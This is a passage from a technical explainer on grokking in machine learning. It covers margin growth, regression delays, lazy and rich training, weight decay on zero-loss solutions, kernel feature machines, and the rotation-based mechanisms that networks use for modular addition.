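This happens because the gradient comes increasingly from the examples with the lowest scores. Once an example's score is well on the right side, its contribution to the gradient is proportional to e raised to minus that score. An example with a score of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. When the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, have any influence, and they determine the direction ŵ. In the two-feature classifier,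 the weights were turning towards this direction when they moved from (1, 3) towards equal values.

The turn is extremely slow. The remaining difference in direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, while the training loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Halving the difference therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again takes a trillion steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes late training in such a model as growth in the norm combined with a slow rotation, and only the rotation can change an answer.

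The growing weights raise the loss on any held-out example the classifier still gets wrong, so Soudry and colleagues advise against using the held-out loss to decide when to stop training.

The slow turn added very little accuracy, if any, in the paper's own example, a network trained without regularisation on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The training error was zero at both 2,000 and 4,000 passes through the data. Between the two, the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003, the validation loss rose from 1.01 to 1.18, and the validation error fell from 8.92% to 8.9%, a difference of two images in 10,000. Even this small gain might have come from changes in the network's features, because the theorem covers only the training of a single layer, under restrictive conditions.

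The direction the weights settle on also depends on the optimiser and the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights needn't turn towards the maximum margin if the loss falls too slowly as the scores increase. In one of Soudry and colleagues' simulations, Adam also reached zero training error but settled on a different direction from gradient descent. Power and colleagues' division run had no weight decay, but it used Adam, so the theorem doesn't explain that run directly.

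A linear classifier can still have a very long delay if the test is demanding enough. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) adds a bias, a constant term in the score, and follows it through training. If one class has more support vectors than the other, the imbalance pushes the bias away from zero and moves the boundary off its ideal position. With a ratio of four to three, for instance, the bias settles near ½ log(4/3), or 0.14. The other weights keep growing as log t, so the bias matters less and less in comparison, and the boundary slowly moves back towards its ideal position.

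In their simulations the inputs were points in a square ten units wide. Accuracy on ordinary test points reached 100% within about 100 passes through the data. On test points within 0.01 units of the true boundary, it rose, fell again, and recovered only after about 100,000 passes. Vedantam and colleagues say they do not see grokking in its usual form. The two test sets show that the learned boundary was only slightly wrong for a long time, whereas in the usual form the network is wrong about nearly every new input.

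### Two losses that shrink at different rates

Linear regression can produce a larger delay. In the model of Levi and colleagues, a "teacher" with fixed weights T labels inputs whose d coordinates are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A "student" with weights S learns from n of these labelled inputs. The student's prediction on an input x is wrong by D·x, where D = S − T.

The training loss is the average of (D·x)² over the n training inputs, which equals

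DᵀΣD,

where Σ is a d × d table of how the coordinates vary together in the training set, known as the covariance matrix. Over all possible inputs the coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally, so there Σ becomes the identity matrix and the test loss is simply ‖D‖², the squared length of D. Both losses measure the same error D, but the training loss gives more weight to the directions in which the training inputs happen to vary most.

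Gradient descent follows the training loss, so it corrects the error fastest in those directions. Take one of the perpendicular directions that Σ defines (its eigenvectors), let ν be the average squared size of the training inputs along it, and let c be the student's starting error in that direction. With a small learning rate η and no weight decay, the error after t steps is c·e^(−2ηνt). Adding up the squares over all directions gives

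training loss = sum of ν c² e^(−4ηνt)

test loss = sum of c² e^(−4ηνt).

A direction in which the training inputs hardly vary has a small ν. The student's error in that direction adds little to the training loss and shrinks slowly, but it counts in full towards the test loss.

When d and n are large and λ is below 1, random matrix theory gives values of ν from (1 − √λ)² to (1 + √λ)². In this model λ is the ratio d/n, not the strength of weight decay. With λ = 0.1 the smallest ν is 0.47, so the student learns every direction at a similar pace. With λ = 0.9 the values run from 0.0026 to 3.8, so the largest is more than 1,400 times the smallest.

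Late in training only the slowest directions still matter. Both losses then shrink at the same rate, 4η(1 − √λ)², but the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √λ)², which is about 380 for λ = 0.9. To reach a level that the training loss has already passed, the test loss has to shrink by that factor, and the time this takes is the delay:

log(1 / (1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

At a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives about 41 steps for λ = 0.1 and about 56,400 for λ = 0.9. The delay grows without limit as λ approaches 1. A modest reduction in the number of examples can therefore turn an unnoticeable delay into a very long one, as Power and colleagues found with their tables.

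The formula is an approximation for late times and very small error thresholds. In their main simulations, Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below 0.001. At that threshold, with λ = 0.9, their late-time expressions for the training and test losses give 95% training accuracy at about 2,400 steps and 95% test accuracy at about 23,000. The delay is then about 20,000 steps rather than 56,400.

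### Is the jump only an artefact?

Accuracy in this model is a fixed function of the loss. If ε is the threshold on the squared error and L is the loss, then

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. At a loss of 100ε the accuracy is 8%, at 10ε it is 25%, at ε it is 68%, and at ε/4 it is 95%. While the test loss falls steadily from a high value towards 100ε, the accuracy curve looks flat. Levi and colleagues base their claim of an artefact on this link.

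The threshold makes the rise sharp, but it doesn't cause the lag. Even in a plot of the losses alone, the test loss is hundreds of times larger than the training loss late in training, and a student that has just fitted its training set does make worse predictions on new inputs.

The argument also doesn't automatically extend to classification. Levi and colleagues describe the direct link between loss and accuracy as a peculiarity of their model. A classifier's answer is whichever option scores highest, so the researcher has no threshold to choose. In the division run, the held-out loss also rose for about 100,000 steps before it fell. Without weight decay, every term in the linear model's test loss shrinks from the start, so that loss can never rise. The linear model's mechanism therefore can't fully explain the division run.

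Another linear model comes closer. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, studied a classifier trained with cross-entropy on two clouds of points. One coordinate separates the clouds perfectly, and d further coordinates contain only noise. Let b be the size of the weight on the useful coordinate, ‖S‖ the norm of the weights on the noise, and σ the size of the noise relative to the useful signal. Test accuracy is then

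Φ(b / (σ‖S‖)),

which has the same form as in Gning and Dohmatob's model of core and nuisance features.

Long-run test accuracy depends on whether the noise alone can separate the training examples. If it can, training keeps lowering the loss by increasing both kinds of weight together, and test accuracy never reaches 100%. If it can't, increasing the noise weights eventually raises the loss on some training examples, so ‖S‖ settles at a finite value while b keeps growing, and test accuracy approaches 100%. For large datasets, the threshold is d/n = ½, or 20,000 noise coordinates for 40,000 training examples.

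Grokking appears just below that line. The noise almost separates the examples, so the classifier follows nearly the same path as one that will never generalise fully, and ‖S‖ has to become very large before it stops growing. Beck and colleagues show that the delay can be arbitrarily long as d/n approaches ½ from below. The test loss rises and then falls, and test accuracy improves late, without weight decay or a threshold on the size of an error. The falling training loss drives the gain by changing only the relative sizes of coordinates that were there from the start.

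Their result gives another reason not to equate larger margins with better generalisation. Above the line, gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction, but final test accuracy is lower when the noise separates the training examples more widely.

### Weight decay acting on fixed features

With more features than training examples, some directions in the weights have no effect on any training prediction. In Levi and colleagues' model, this happens when λ exceeds 1. Only weight decay can change the weights in those directions. Without it, the student's error there stays the same, and a fraction 1 − 1/λ of the starting test loss remains, which is a third for λ = 1.5.

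Xu and colleagues proved that this is enough for grokking. They studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, for any fixed set of features and any teacher that is linear in them. The gradient changes the student's weights only within the space spanned by the training examples' features, where the student quickly fits the data. The part of its random initial weights outside that space fades in a time inversely proportional to the decay strength, as in Kim's theory. They prove that the student fits the training data early, that its test loss stays high for as long as one likes if the decay is weak enough, and that it eventually generalises if there are enough examples.

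Their main experiments used 1,000 features, 100 examples, a learning rate of 1 and a decay strength of 0.0001. For these settings, their bounds imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps and that the test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Cutting the decay strength to a tenth would raise the 12,000 to 120,000 and barely change the 1,500.

The student has learned little by the end of such a run. The teacher's outputs are so small in this set-up that a student with all its weights at zero would have a test loss of about 0.001, well under the threshold. At the start the test loss is about 1, almost all of it due to the random starting weights. The late gain therefore requires only that weight decay remove the effect of those starting weights. The theorem is more general than the experiment, but the experiment shows that test loss can fall late in training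 without the student learning much from the teacher.

Miller and colleagues built an even smaller example, with two training points and four features computed from a single number x: x, x², x³ and sin(100x). Only x was a useful feature. They started its weight at 0.0005 and the other three at 0.9, and they report that a clear demonstration needed such an unusual start. Validation accuracy was well below training accuracy from about 20 passes through the data to about 1,000, and nearly matched it by 2,000. This late gain did not occur without weight decay.

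Miller and colleagues also found late gains in Gaussian process classifiers, which judge a new input by its similarity to the training inputs. These are a less clear example of fixed features, because training changed how similarity was measured, including how close two inputs must be to count as alike. The late gains disappeared when they removed the part of the training objective that penalises complexity.

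In ridge regression, weight decay causes the late gain even though the features stay fixed. So if a network fails to generalise without weight decay, that is not evidence that its features changed when it did generalise.

### Where linear models stop

These models show that test accuracy can rise late without the model learning a new algorithm or even a new feature. The other familiar signs of grokking aren't proof of such learning either. A delay that lengthens sharply as the training set shrinks, a test loss that rises before it falls, and a dependence on weight decay each appear in at least one linear model.

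Some networks behave enough like linear models for the same analysis to apply. Levi and colleagues' formulas closely matched the training of a network with 200 hidden units and a smooth nonlinearity. Xu and colleagues saw late gains in a network of 10,000 hidden units whose first layer they fixed at random values, so training could only reweight its features. When they trained both layers of a smaller network, the delay still depended on the decay strength in much the same way. But that network's task was to output zero for every input, which requires no useful features.

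Modular addition is different, because no linear model of the bare symbols can do it. Such a model gives each possible answer c a score of the form u(x) + v(y), with separate functions u and v for each c. On a clock with p hours, the pairs that add up to 3 include every value of x and every value of y exactly once, so the total score of answer c over these pairs is the sum of all its u values and all its v values. The same is true for any other sum, so each answer has the same total for every sum. If the model were right on the whole table, answer 3 would need a higher total than answer 4 over the pairs that add up to 3 and a lower total over the pairs that add up to 4, which is impossible.

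A network that fills in the whole addition table must therefore use features that combine the two numbers, but it may have had them before training began. A layer with enough random hidden units already contains such combinations, and a readout could in principle learn to use them late, as the linear models do.

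## Models whose features change after the data are fitted

A network with hidden layers can change its features during training. Researchers call training lazy when the features hardly change, so that the network behaves like a linear model, and rich when they change substantially.

A model with only two weights can train in either way. It multiplies its input x by a weight a, then by a second weight b, so its output is abx and its only hidden feature is ax. As Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, gradient descent changes each weight at a rate proportional to the other, and a² − b² stays constant if the steps are small. Suppose b starts at zero and the product ab has to reach 1. If a starts at 10, it ends at 10.0005 and b ends at 0.1, so nearly all the change in the output comes from b and the feature barely changes. If a starts at 0.1, both weights end close to 1 and the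 feature grows tenfold. The feature in this model can change only in size, but in a larger network rich training can also change which inputs a hidden unit responds to.

In general, the output of a lazy network is approximately

f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where w₀ stands for the initial weights and ∇f(w₀, x) lists how strongly the output responds to each weight at the start. These responses act as fixed features, one for each weight. The formula can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in w, so the results for linear models apply to it. Many papers call this the kernel regime, because such a model can also be described by a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are.

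Very wide layers and large initial weights make training lazy. Multiplying the output by a large constant α has the same effect, because tiny changes in the weights then change the output a lot. The network can fit its training set before its features change much.

### Learning a single direction

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* proposes that a late gain occurs when a network first fits its data lazily, with features that suit the task badly, and learns better features afterwards. Its main example is a network of N hidden units whose readout weights are all fixed at 1:

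f(x) = (α/N) · sum of φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The input x has D random coordinates, and the target is ½(β · x)². The target therefore depends only on how far x extends along one direction, β, which the network has to learn.

The amount of data determines whether a delay is possible. A general quadratic function of D inputs has about D²/2 coefficients. Because the network's initial features favour no direction, the number of examples a lazy network needs to pick out the right function grows as D². But the target depends on only the D numbers in β, so for a network that can turn its hidden units towards β, the number needed grows only as D. For D = 100, that means of the order of 100 examples instead of 10,000. Late generalisation is possible when there are enough examples for rich training to succeed but too few for the lazy solution to work, although the paper doesn't derive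 exact limits for this range.

Two averages over the hidden units describe everything the network computes. If w̄ is the average of the weight vectors wᵢ and M is the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ, then

f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

The network matches the target when w̄ = 0 and αεM = ββᵀ. The first condition means that the linear terms cancel, and the second means that the hidden units all point along β or −β.

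The experiment used plain gradient descent without weight decay. The test loss rose at first because the network was fitting its training examples partly with a linear function, and the target has no linear component. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the hidden units began to align with β and the test loss fell. The weight norm rose during training, so a shrinking norm can't explain the fall in test loss.

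Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. At very large α the network stayed close to the lazy solution and never generalised well. Lowering ε, which makes the initial features worse at representing the target, also lengthened the delay. But it improved the final test loss, because the network could no longer rely on its initial features.

There was no weight decay, so the features could change only because the training loss was low but not zero. The same paper reports that generalisation also improved late in training on addition modulo 23, while the weight norm rose. That experiment also used plain gradient descent without weight decay.

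### A useful feature that grows slowly

A model can also take a long time to rely on a useful feature that was there from the start. Gning and Dohmatob worked out the timing for their model of core and nuisance features. The core input is the label, +1 or −1, multiplied by a small number ε. The model multiplies this input by two weights, u and v, so the core feature's contribution to the correct score is θ = εuv. The nuisance inputs have ordinary weights w. Training uses squared error, and if u and v start equal, then

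dw/dt = (1 − θ)a − (B + λI)w

dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − θ − a · w)θ − 2λθ.

Here a is the average product of the label and the nuisance inputs over the training set, B is the nuisance inputs' covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of weight decay.

When ε and λ are small, θ changes slowly, and the nuisance weights settle while it has hardly moved. They fit as much as they can of whatever the core feature leaves unexplained. With d nuisance features and n training examples, they can account for a fraction d/n of it, on average. The second equation then becomes approximately

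dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − d/n)θ(1 − θ) − 2λθ.

Without weight decay, θ follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first because its growth rate is proportional to its size, then grows faster, and then levels off at 1. Nam and colleagues describe the same feedback between multiplied weights in other models.

In the earlier simulation with 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, the nuisance features can bring training accuracy to about 99.9% in the fast phase, while test accuracy stays near chance if θ starts small. The average squared error on the training set is still about 0.1, and this error makes θ grow.

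Test accuracy reaches 95% when θ/‖w‖ is 1.645. In this example ‖w‖ is about 3(1 − θ), so θ has to reach 0.83. If θ starts at 0.01, this takes about 3,100 units of time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If θ starts at 0.001, this takes about 4,250 units.

The equation also explains why weight decay can prevent the gain. The core feature's contribution grows at a rate of at most 2ε(1 − d/n)θ, or 0.002θ here. A decay strength of 0.001 pulls it down at exactly that rate, so it never takes off. With weaker decay, θ levels off at

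1 − λ / (ε(1 − d/n)),

which exceeds 0.83 only if λ is below about 0.00017. With 395 nuisance features the limit is stricter still. A decay strength of 0.00001 lets θ reach 0.92, but 95% test accuracy requires 0.94.

If there are more nuisance features than examples, the nuisance features can fit every label exactly. No training error then remains to make θ grow, and weight decay shrinks it to zero. Weight decay favours memorisation in this case because memorising takes smaller weights. With 800 nuisance features and 400 examples, nuisance weights with a squared norm of about 1 can fit the labels, whereas using the core feature alone would require u = v = 10, a squared norm of 200.

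### Moving through solutions with zero loss

Once the squared error on the training set reaches zero, its gradient is also zero, because each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the error on that example. For the same reason, choosing random batches of examples adds no noise. Only weight decay or noise from another source, such as random errors added to the labels at every step, can still move the weights.

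Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir write in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. The network with the quadratic target is a counterexample, but its training loss was still above zero when its features changed.

A large network usually has infinitely many settings of its weights with zero loss. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on the single sum 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this sum. If the weights start at (−1, 1), gradient descent raises both equally, to about (0, 2). The model now gets its training example right but gives 2 for 3 + 1. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of solutions to about (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly.

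Weight decay pulls the weights straight towards zero, which takes them slightly off the line. This creates a tiny training error, whose gradient pushes them back. Together, the two effects move the weights slowly along the line. In practice, the loss therefore stays slightly above zero, but its gradient only keeps the weights close to the line.

Boursier and colleagues proved that training splits into these two phases for a wide range of models as the decay strength λ approaches zero. The weights first follow the path they would have taken without decay, until they reach a solution. The slow phase then obeys

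dw/ds = −P(w)w, with s = λt,

where P(w) keeps only the part of a movement that stays within the set of solutions. In Musat's example, the slow phase is approximately

w = (1 − e^(−s), 1 + e^(−s)),

which starts at (0, 2) and approaches (1, 1). As in Kim's theory, the time this takes is inversely proportional to the decay strength. The weight norm can only fall during the slow phase. In Musat's linear example the features stay fixed, but in a network the set of solutions is generally curved, and moving along it can change the features.

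Boursier and colleagues demonstrated such a change by training a model to fill in a table of 20 rows and 20 columns, half of whose entries were visible. The model learned ten numbers for each row and ten for each column, and predicted an entry by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the products. Three numbers per row and column would have been enough to produce the true table. The model quickly fitted the visible entries using all ten components. Much later, all but three components shrank to almost nothing, and the model predicted the hidden entries correctly.

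The theorem doesn't guarantee that test answers will improve, because the solution with the smallest weights can be wrong. Suppose the same kind of model is trained on three of the four entries in the corner of a multiplication table, with 1 and 2 in the first row and 2 at the start of the second. Filling in the missing entry correctly, with 4, requires a squared weight norm of at least 10, but filling it in with 1 requires only 8. Weight decay would favour the wrong answer unless the model were trained on more of the table.

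### Why small weights can favour better features

Musat also studied how weight decay shapes the first layer of a two-layer network. Suppose the readout always fits the training set exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so. Let W₁ be the first layer's weights, H the hidden units' values on the training examples and Y the targets. Weight decay then lowers

‖W₁‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y),

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The second term is the squared norm of the readout weights. It is small when the hidden features make the answers easy to read out, so weight decay pushes the first layer towards such features even though the training answers are already perfect.

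Musat turned this expression into an update rule for the first layer and simulated it on addition with a 37-hour clock. The network had 512 hidden units and trained on 70% of the 703 possible unordered pairs. At each step the simulation updated the first layer and recomputed the readout, which kept the training loss at exactly zero. In five runs, test accuracy was no better than chance for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The vectors representing the numbers formed circles.

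The improvement in the simulation must have come from better features. The simulation rules out further fitting as the cause. It also rules out a readout that was slow to use features the network already had, because at every step the readout was the smallest exact fit to the current features.

People don't normally recompute the readout when they train networks, so Musat also trained some small networks on modular addition in the usual way, with squared error and weight decay. The updates followed the predicted direction most closely while the networks were generalising, so the theory describes at least some ordinary training too.

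### When the lazy phase ends

A slow drift doesn't by itself explain why test performance can stay poor for most of a run and then improve sharply. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, derived such a change for networks with large initial weights and weak decay. They multiplied a fixed set of starting weights w₀ by a large number α, having chosen w₀ so that the network's initial output is zero. In the early phase,

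w(t) ≈ α e^(−λt) w₀.

The weights shrink but hardly change direction, so the features change only in size. While the weights are large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the data. This stops being true when α e^(−λt) falls to about 1, at time (log α)/λ.

Lyu and colleagues proved that, for any small fraction c and in the limit of large α, the network still gives the lazy solution at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ. By time (1 + c)(log α)/λ, its weights have at some point come close to satisfying the conditions for a maximum-margin solution in classification, or a minimum-norm solution in regression. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the best such solution.

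One test of the theory used a 97 × 97 multiplication table, with entries scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and 5% of them visible. The lazy solution fills a hidden entry with zero unless the entry's mirror image across the diagonal is visible. The model fitted its training entries within about 10 steps, but its test loss fell sharply only after about a million. The estimate (log α)/λ gives about 230,000 steps for the settings used, which is too low by roughly a factor of four.

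In a second experiment, each example had 100,000 inputs, of which only three determined the label. The model gave each input a weight of the form u² − v². Early in training it spread weight across many inputs, and later it concentrated weight on a few. By the standard bounds, ignoring constant factors, the early solution needs about 300,000 examples to generalise and the late one needs about 100. The model was trained on 256 examples, and its test accuracy rose to 100% late in training. The inputs were fixed, so in this case leaving the lazy phase changed how much the model relied on each input but did not create new ones.

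Lyu and colleagues also reversed the effect by choosing data that suited the early solution. The model reached 100% test accuracy soon after training began, but after much longer training its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%. The late phase helps only if it leads to a solution that suits the task.

Weight decay also affected how sharp the change was. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition with a 97-hour clock. With weak decay, test accuracy jumped to 100% some time after the network had fitted its training set. Without decay, the network still generalised, but gradually, and this could take exponentially longer than fitting the training set. Power and colleagues' division run also had no weight decay and a long, gradual rise in test accuracy, but it used a transformer trained with Adam, so the resemblance may be superficial.

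### Fitting the data exactly at every step

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, removed the falling training loss in a different way. They used a kernel machine, which scores each answer by a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training inputs. Solving a set of linear equations gives weights that fit the training targets exactly. The similarity between inputs x and x′ was

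k(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²,

where the feature matrix M determines how the parts of the inputs count towards it.

An ordinary kernel machine keeps M fixed. Mallinar and colleagues used a Recursive Feature Machine, which starts with the identity matrix and repeats two steps. It first fits the training set exactly. It then measures how the outputs respond to small changes in each training input and sets

M = √(average of JJᵀ),

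where J holds the gradients of all the outputs with respect to the input. This gives more influence to the parts of the input that affect the outputs most. The procedure involves no gradient descent and no weight decay.

The kernel machine's task was addition on a 61-hour clock, or addition modulo 61. Each input has 122 zeros and ones, with a single 1 marking each of the two numbers. At first, two different sums have a similarity of 1 if they share a number in the same position and 0 otherwise. The score of any answer to an unseen sum is therefore a function of the first number plus a function of the second. No model of that form can represent modular addition, so the kernel machine has to change its features to solve the task.

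The training loss was zero to within the computer's rounding error at every iteration, and training accuracy was always 100%. For about the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss barely changed. Test accuracy then jumped to 100%.

The feature matrix M had been changing all along. The blocks that link the first number to the second gradually became striped, with constant values along each diagonal. Their measured deviation from this pattern fell almost linearly during the first ten iterations. For multiplication, the same stripes appeared after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers in the way that turns multiplication into addition.

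The stripes were also enough to produce generalisation. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs to an ordinary kernel machine with a random striped matrix, it learned addition and multiplication without feature learning, and did better than the Recursive Feature Machine. Forcing the Recursive Feature Machine's matrix to have stripes during the iterations also made it generalise earlier.

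A late gain evidently doesn't require a falling training loss, and in this model it comes entirely from improved features. But the second step of the algorithm changes the features by design, so the experiment doesn't show what changes them in a neural network. Mallinar and colleagues found similar stripes in networks with one hidden layer, but the training loss of those networks was falling gradually, so they couldn't separate the effect of improved features from that of the falling loss. They remark that a network needs some training loss to train, although Musat's simulation suggests that weight decay can improve features even when the loss is zero.

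They also dispute the explanation of grokking as a move from lazy to rich training, because the features of their Recursive Feature Machines improve from the first iteration. This counts against the explanation as a universal one, but it is weaker evidence about networks, since a Recursive Feature Machine rebuilds its features at every iteration and can't have a lazy phase. Their results for networks are mixed. The similarity between the current and final features rose early for all four arithmetic operations, but the stripes began to form late for addition and subtraction.

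### How far the proofs reach

| Result | Models covered | Loss | Weight decay | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gning and Dohmatob | One core feature with two multiplied weights, plus nuisance features | Squared error | None or weak | Many examples, more than there are nuisance features; a very weak core feature |
| Boursier and colleagues | Smooth models in general | Any smooth loss for which the weights stay bounded without decay | Approaching zero | The solutions form a smooth surface |
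| Musat | Smooth networks with at least as many weights as training outputs | Squared error | Approaching zero | Training starts from an exact fit |
| Lyu and colleagues | Smooth networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights | Exponential loss or squared error | Weak but not zero | Very large initial weights; initial output of zero |
| Mallinar and colleagues | Kernel machines with prescribed striped matrices | Squared error | None | Training on the whole table |

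The first four results describe gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Mallinar and colleagues prove that suitable striped matrices solve modular arithmetic, but they do not prove that their algorithm will find those matrices from part of the table.

None of these proofs covers the transformers in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. Those networks were trained using Adam or AdamW with cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero at finite weights, so there is no set of zero-loss solutions for the weights to move through. Boursier and colleagues leave that case to future work. Lyu and colleagues' scaling assumption also fails for transformers, because the attention layers contain a softmax, whose output doesn't scale as a power of the weights.

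*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* reports an experiment on the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, trained with AdamW and cross-entropy. The delay between fitting the training data and generalising grew with the output scale α and almost disappeared at α = 0.15, as the lazy-to-rich explanation predicts. But α also multiplies the logits, which affects how quickly the cross-entropy gradient fades once the training answers are right. The length of the delay alone therefore can't establish that the transformer's features were changing during it.

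## The mechanisms found inside networks that generalised late

Researchers have examined the internals of several of these networks to find out how they produce their answers. Most later work builds on Nanda and colleagues' analysis of their one-layer transformer, which had learned addition on a 113-hour clock. It was trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums, or 30%. The network represents each number by a list of 128 values. An attention layer mixes information from the two numbers, in proportions that can depend on the numbers. The mixture goes to 512 hidden units, and a final set of weights turns their outputs into logits.

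### Addition by rotation

The network places the 113 numbers around a circle and adds two of them by adding their angles. The number a has the angle wa, where

w = 2πk/113.

The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The calculation has three steps.

1. The network converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the coordinates of two points on the circle.
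2. It combines products of these to get the coordinates of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

3. It gives each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

In the third step, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights, so the network only has to multiply by constants and add. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b and c differ by a whole number of turns of the clock, that is, when c is the right answer.

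Take 3 + 5 on a seven-hour clock with a frequency of 1, so that each hour is 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). The second step gives

cos: (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

sin: (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78,

which is the position of 1. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
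| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The network can compute 3 + 5 without having trained on that sum, because it only needs the positions of 3 and 5, which it can learn from other sums that contain them.

On a 113-hour clock, the same method with a frequency of 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The margin is about 0.0015, so the network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500 to get a margin of 10. Changing the frequency only moves the near-tie. With a frequency of 14, for example, numbers that differ by 8 sit next to each other on the circle, because 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a whole number of turns. The closest wrong answers are then 8 away from the right one, again with a score of 0.998. (Power and colleagues' ring, in which each number is 8 more than the last, has the same kind of order.)

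Adding scores from several frequencies solves the problem, because different wrong answers come close to the right one at each frequency. Nanda and colleagues' network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are 16 away from it, would score 2.59. The right answer's neighbours, which nearly tied with it at a frequency of 1, would score −1.97.

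In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only logarithmically with the clock's size. By their formula, six frequencies chosen at random on a 113-hour clock give a margin above 0.6 with at least 95% probability. On a clock ten times as large, eight frequencies give a margin above 0.8 with the same probability.

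### Tests on the finished network

Nanda and colleagues supported their account with four kinds of evidence, the first of which was periodic patterns in the network's features. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were appreciably strong in the values that represent the input numbers, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The attention proportions and the hidden units' outputs also rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed.

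They then checked whether the weights carry out the steps of the calculation. Each of the five frequencies needs a cosine and a sine, which makes ten directions in the weights between the hidden units and the logits. What these ten directions leave out has less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. When Nanda and colleagues measured the hidden units' combined output along each direction, they found the products that the second step requires. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

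44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb),

which is close to 44.1 cos(w(a + b)). A weighted sum of the five scores cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

Most individual hidden units also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula combining sines and cosines of a single frequency with products of two such terms explained more than 85% of the variance in the unit's output. Replacing those 433 outputs with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

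A network could contain periodic features without using them, so the ablations are the most important evidence. The table gives the loss after each change.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove every frequency except the five from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden units' outputs | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

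Removing the other frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so on balance they were slightly harmful. The loss was already so low that this improvement matters little, but it shows that the network didn't need them. Without the ten directions, the network did worse than one that gives all 113 answers equal probability, which would have a loss of 4.73.

The finished network's answers therefore rest on a rule that works for the whole table, including the 70% it never trained on. But these tests, like Power and colleagues' pictures, examine only finished networks, so they can't show when the mechanism formed, how the network produced its training answers earlier, or whether replacing that earlier method caused the gain. To investigate the timing, Nanda and colleagues also measured the mechanism during training, which they divide into three phases.

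### Clocks and pizzas

The second step of the calculation requires multiplication, which a hidden unit can't do directly. A hidden unit adds its weighted inputs, then applies a rule known as ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Attention can multiply, because its mixing proportions depend on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues described the hidden units' inputs and outputs but, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, didn't explain how the units turn one into the other.

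Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can solve modular addition in more than one way. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which always mixes the two numbers in equal proportions and so can't multiply them. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock, and proposed that networks with constant attention use another, which they called the pizza.

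The pizza method takes the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle. Its coordinates are

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so finding the line is enough to find the answer. The line is at half the angle of the sum, and the hidden units have to double it. Their score for c is then approximately

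|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

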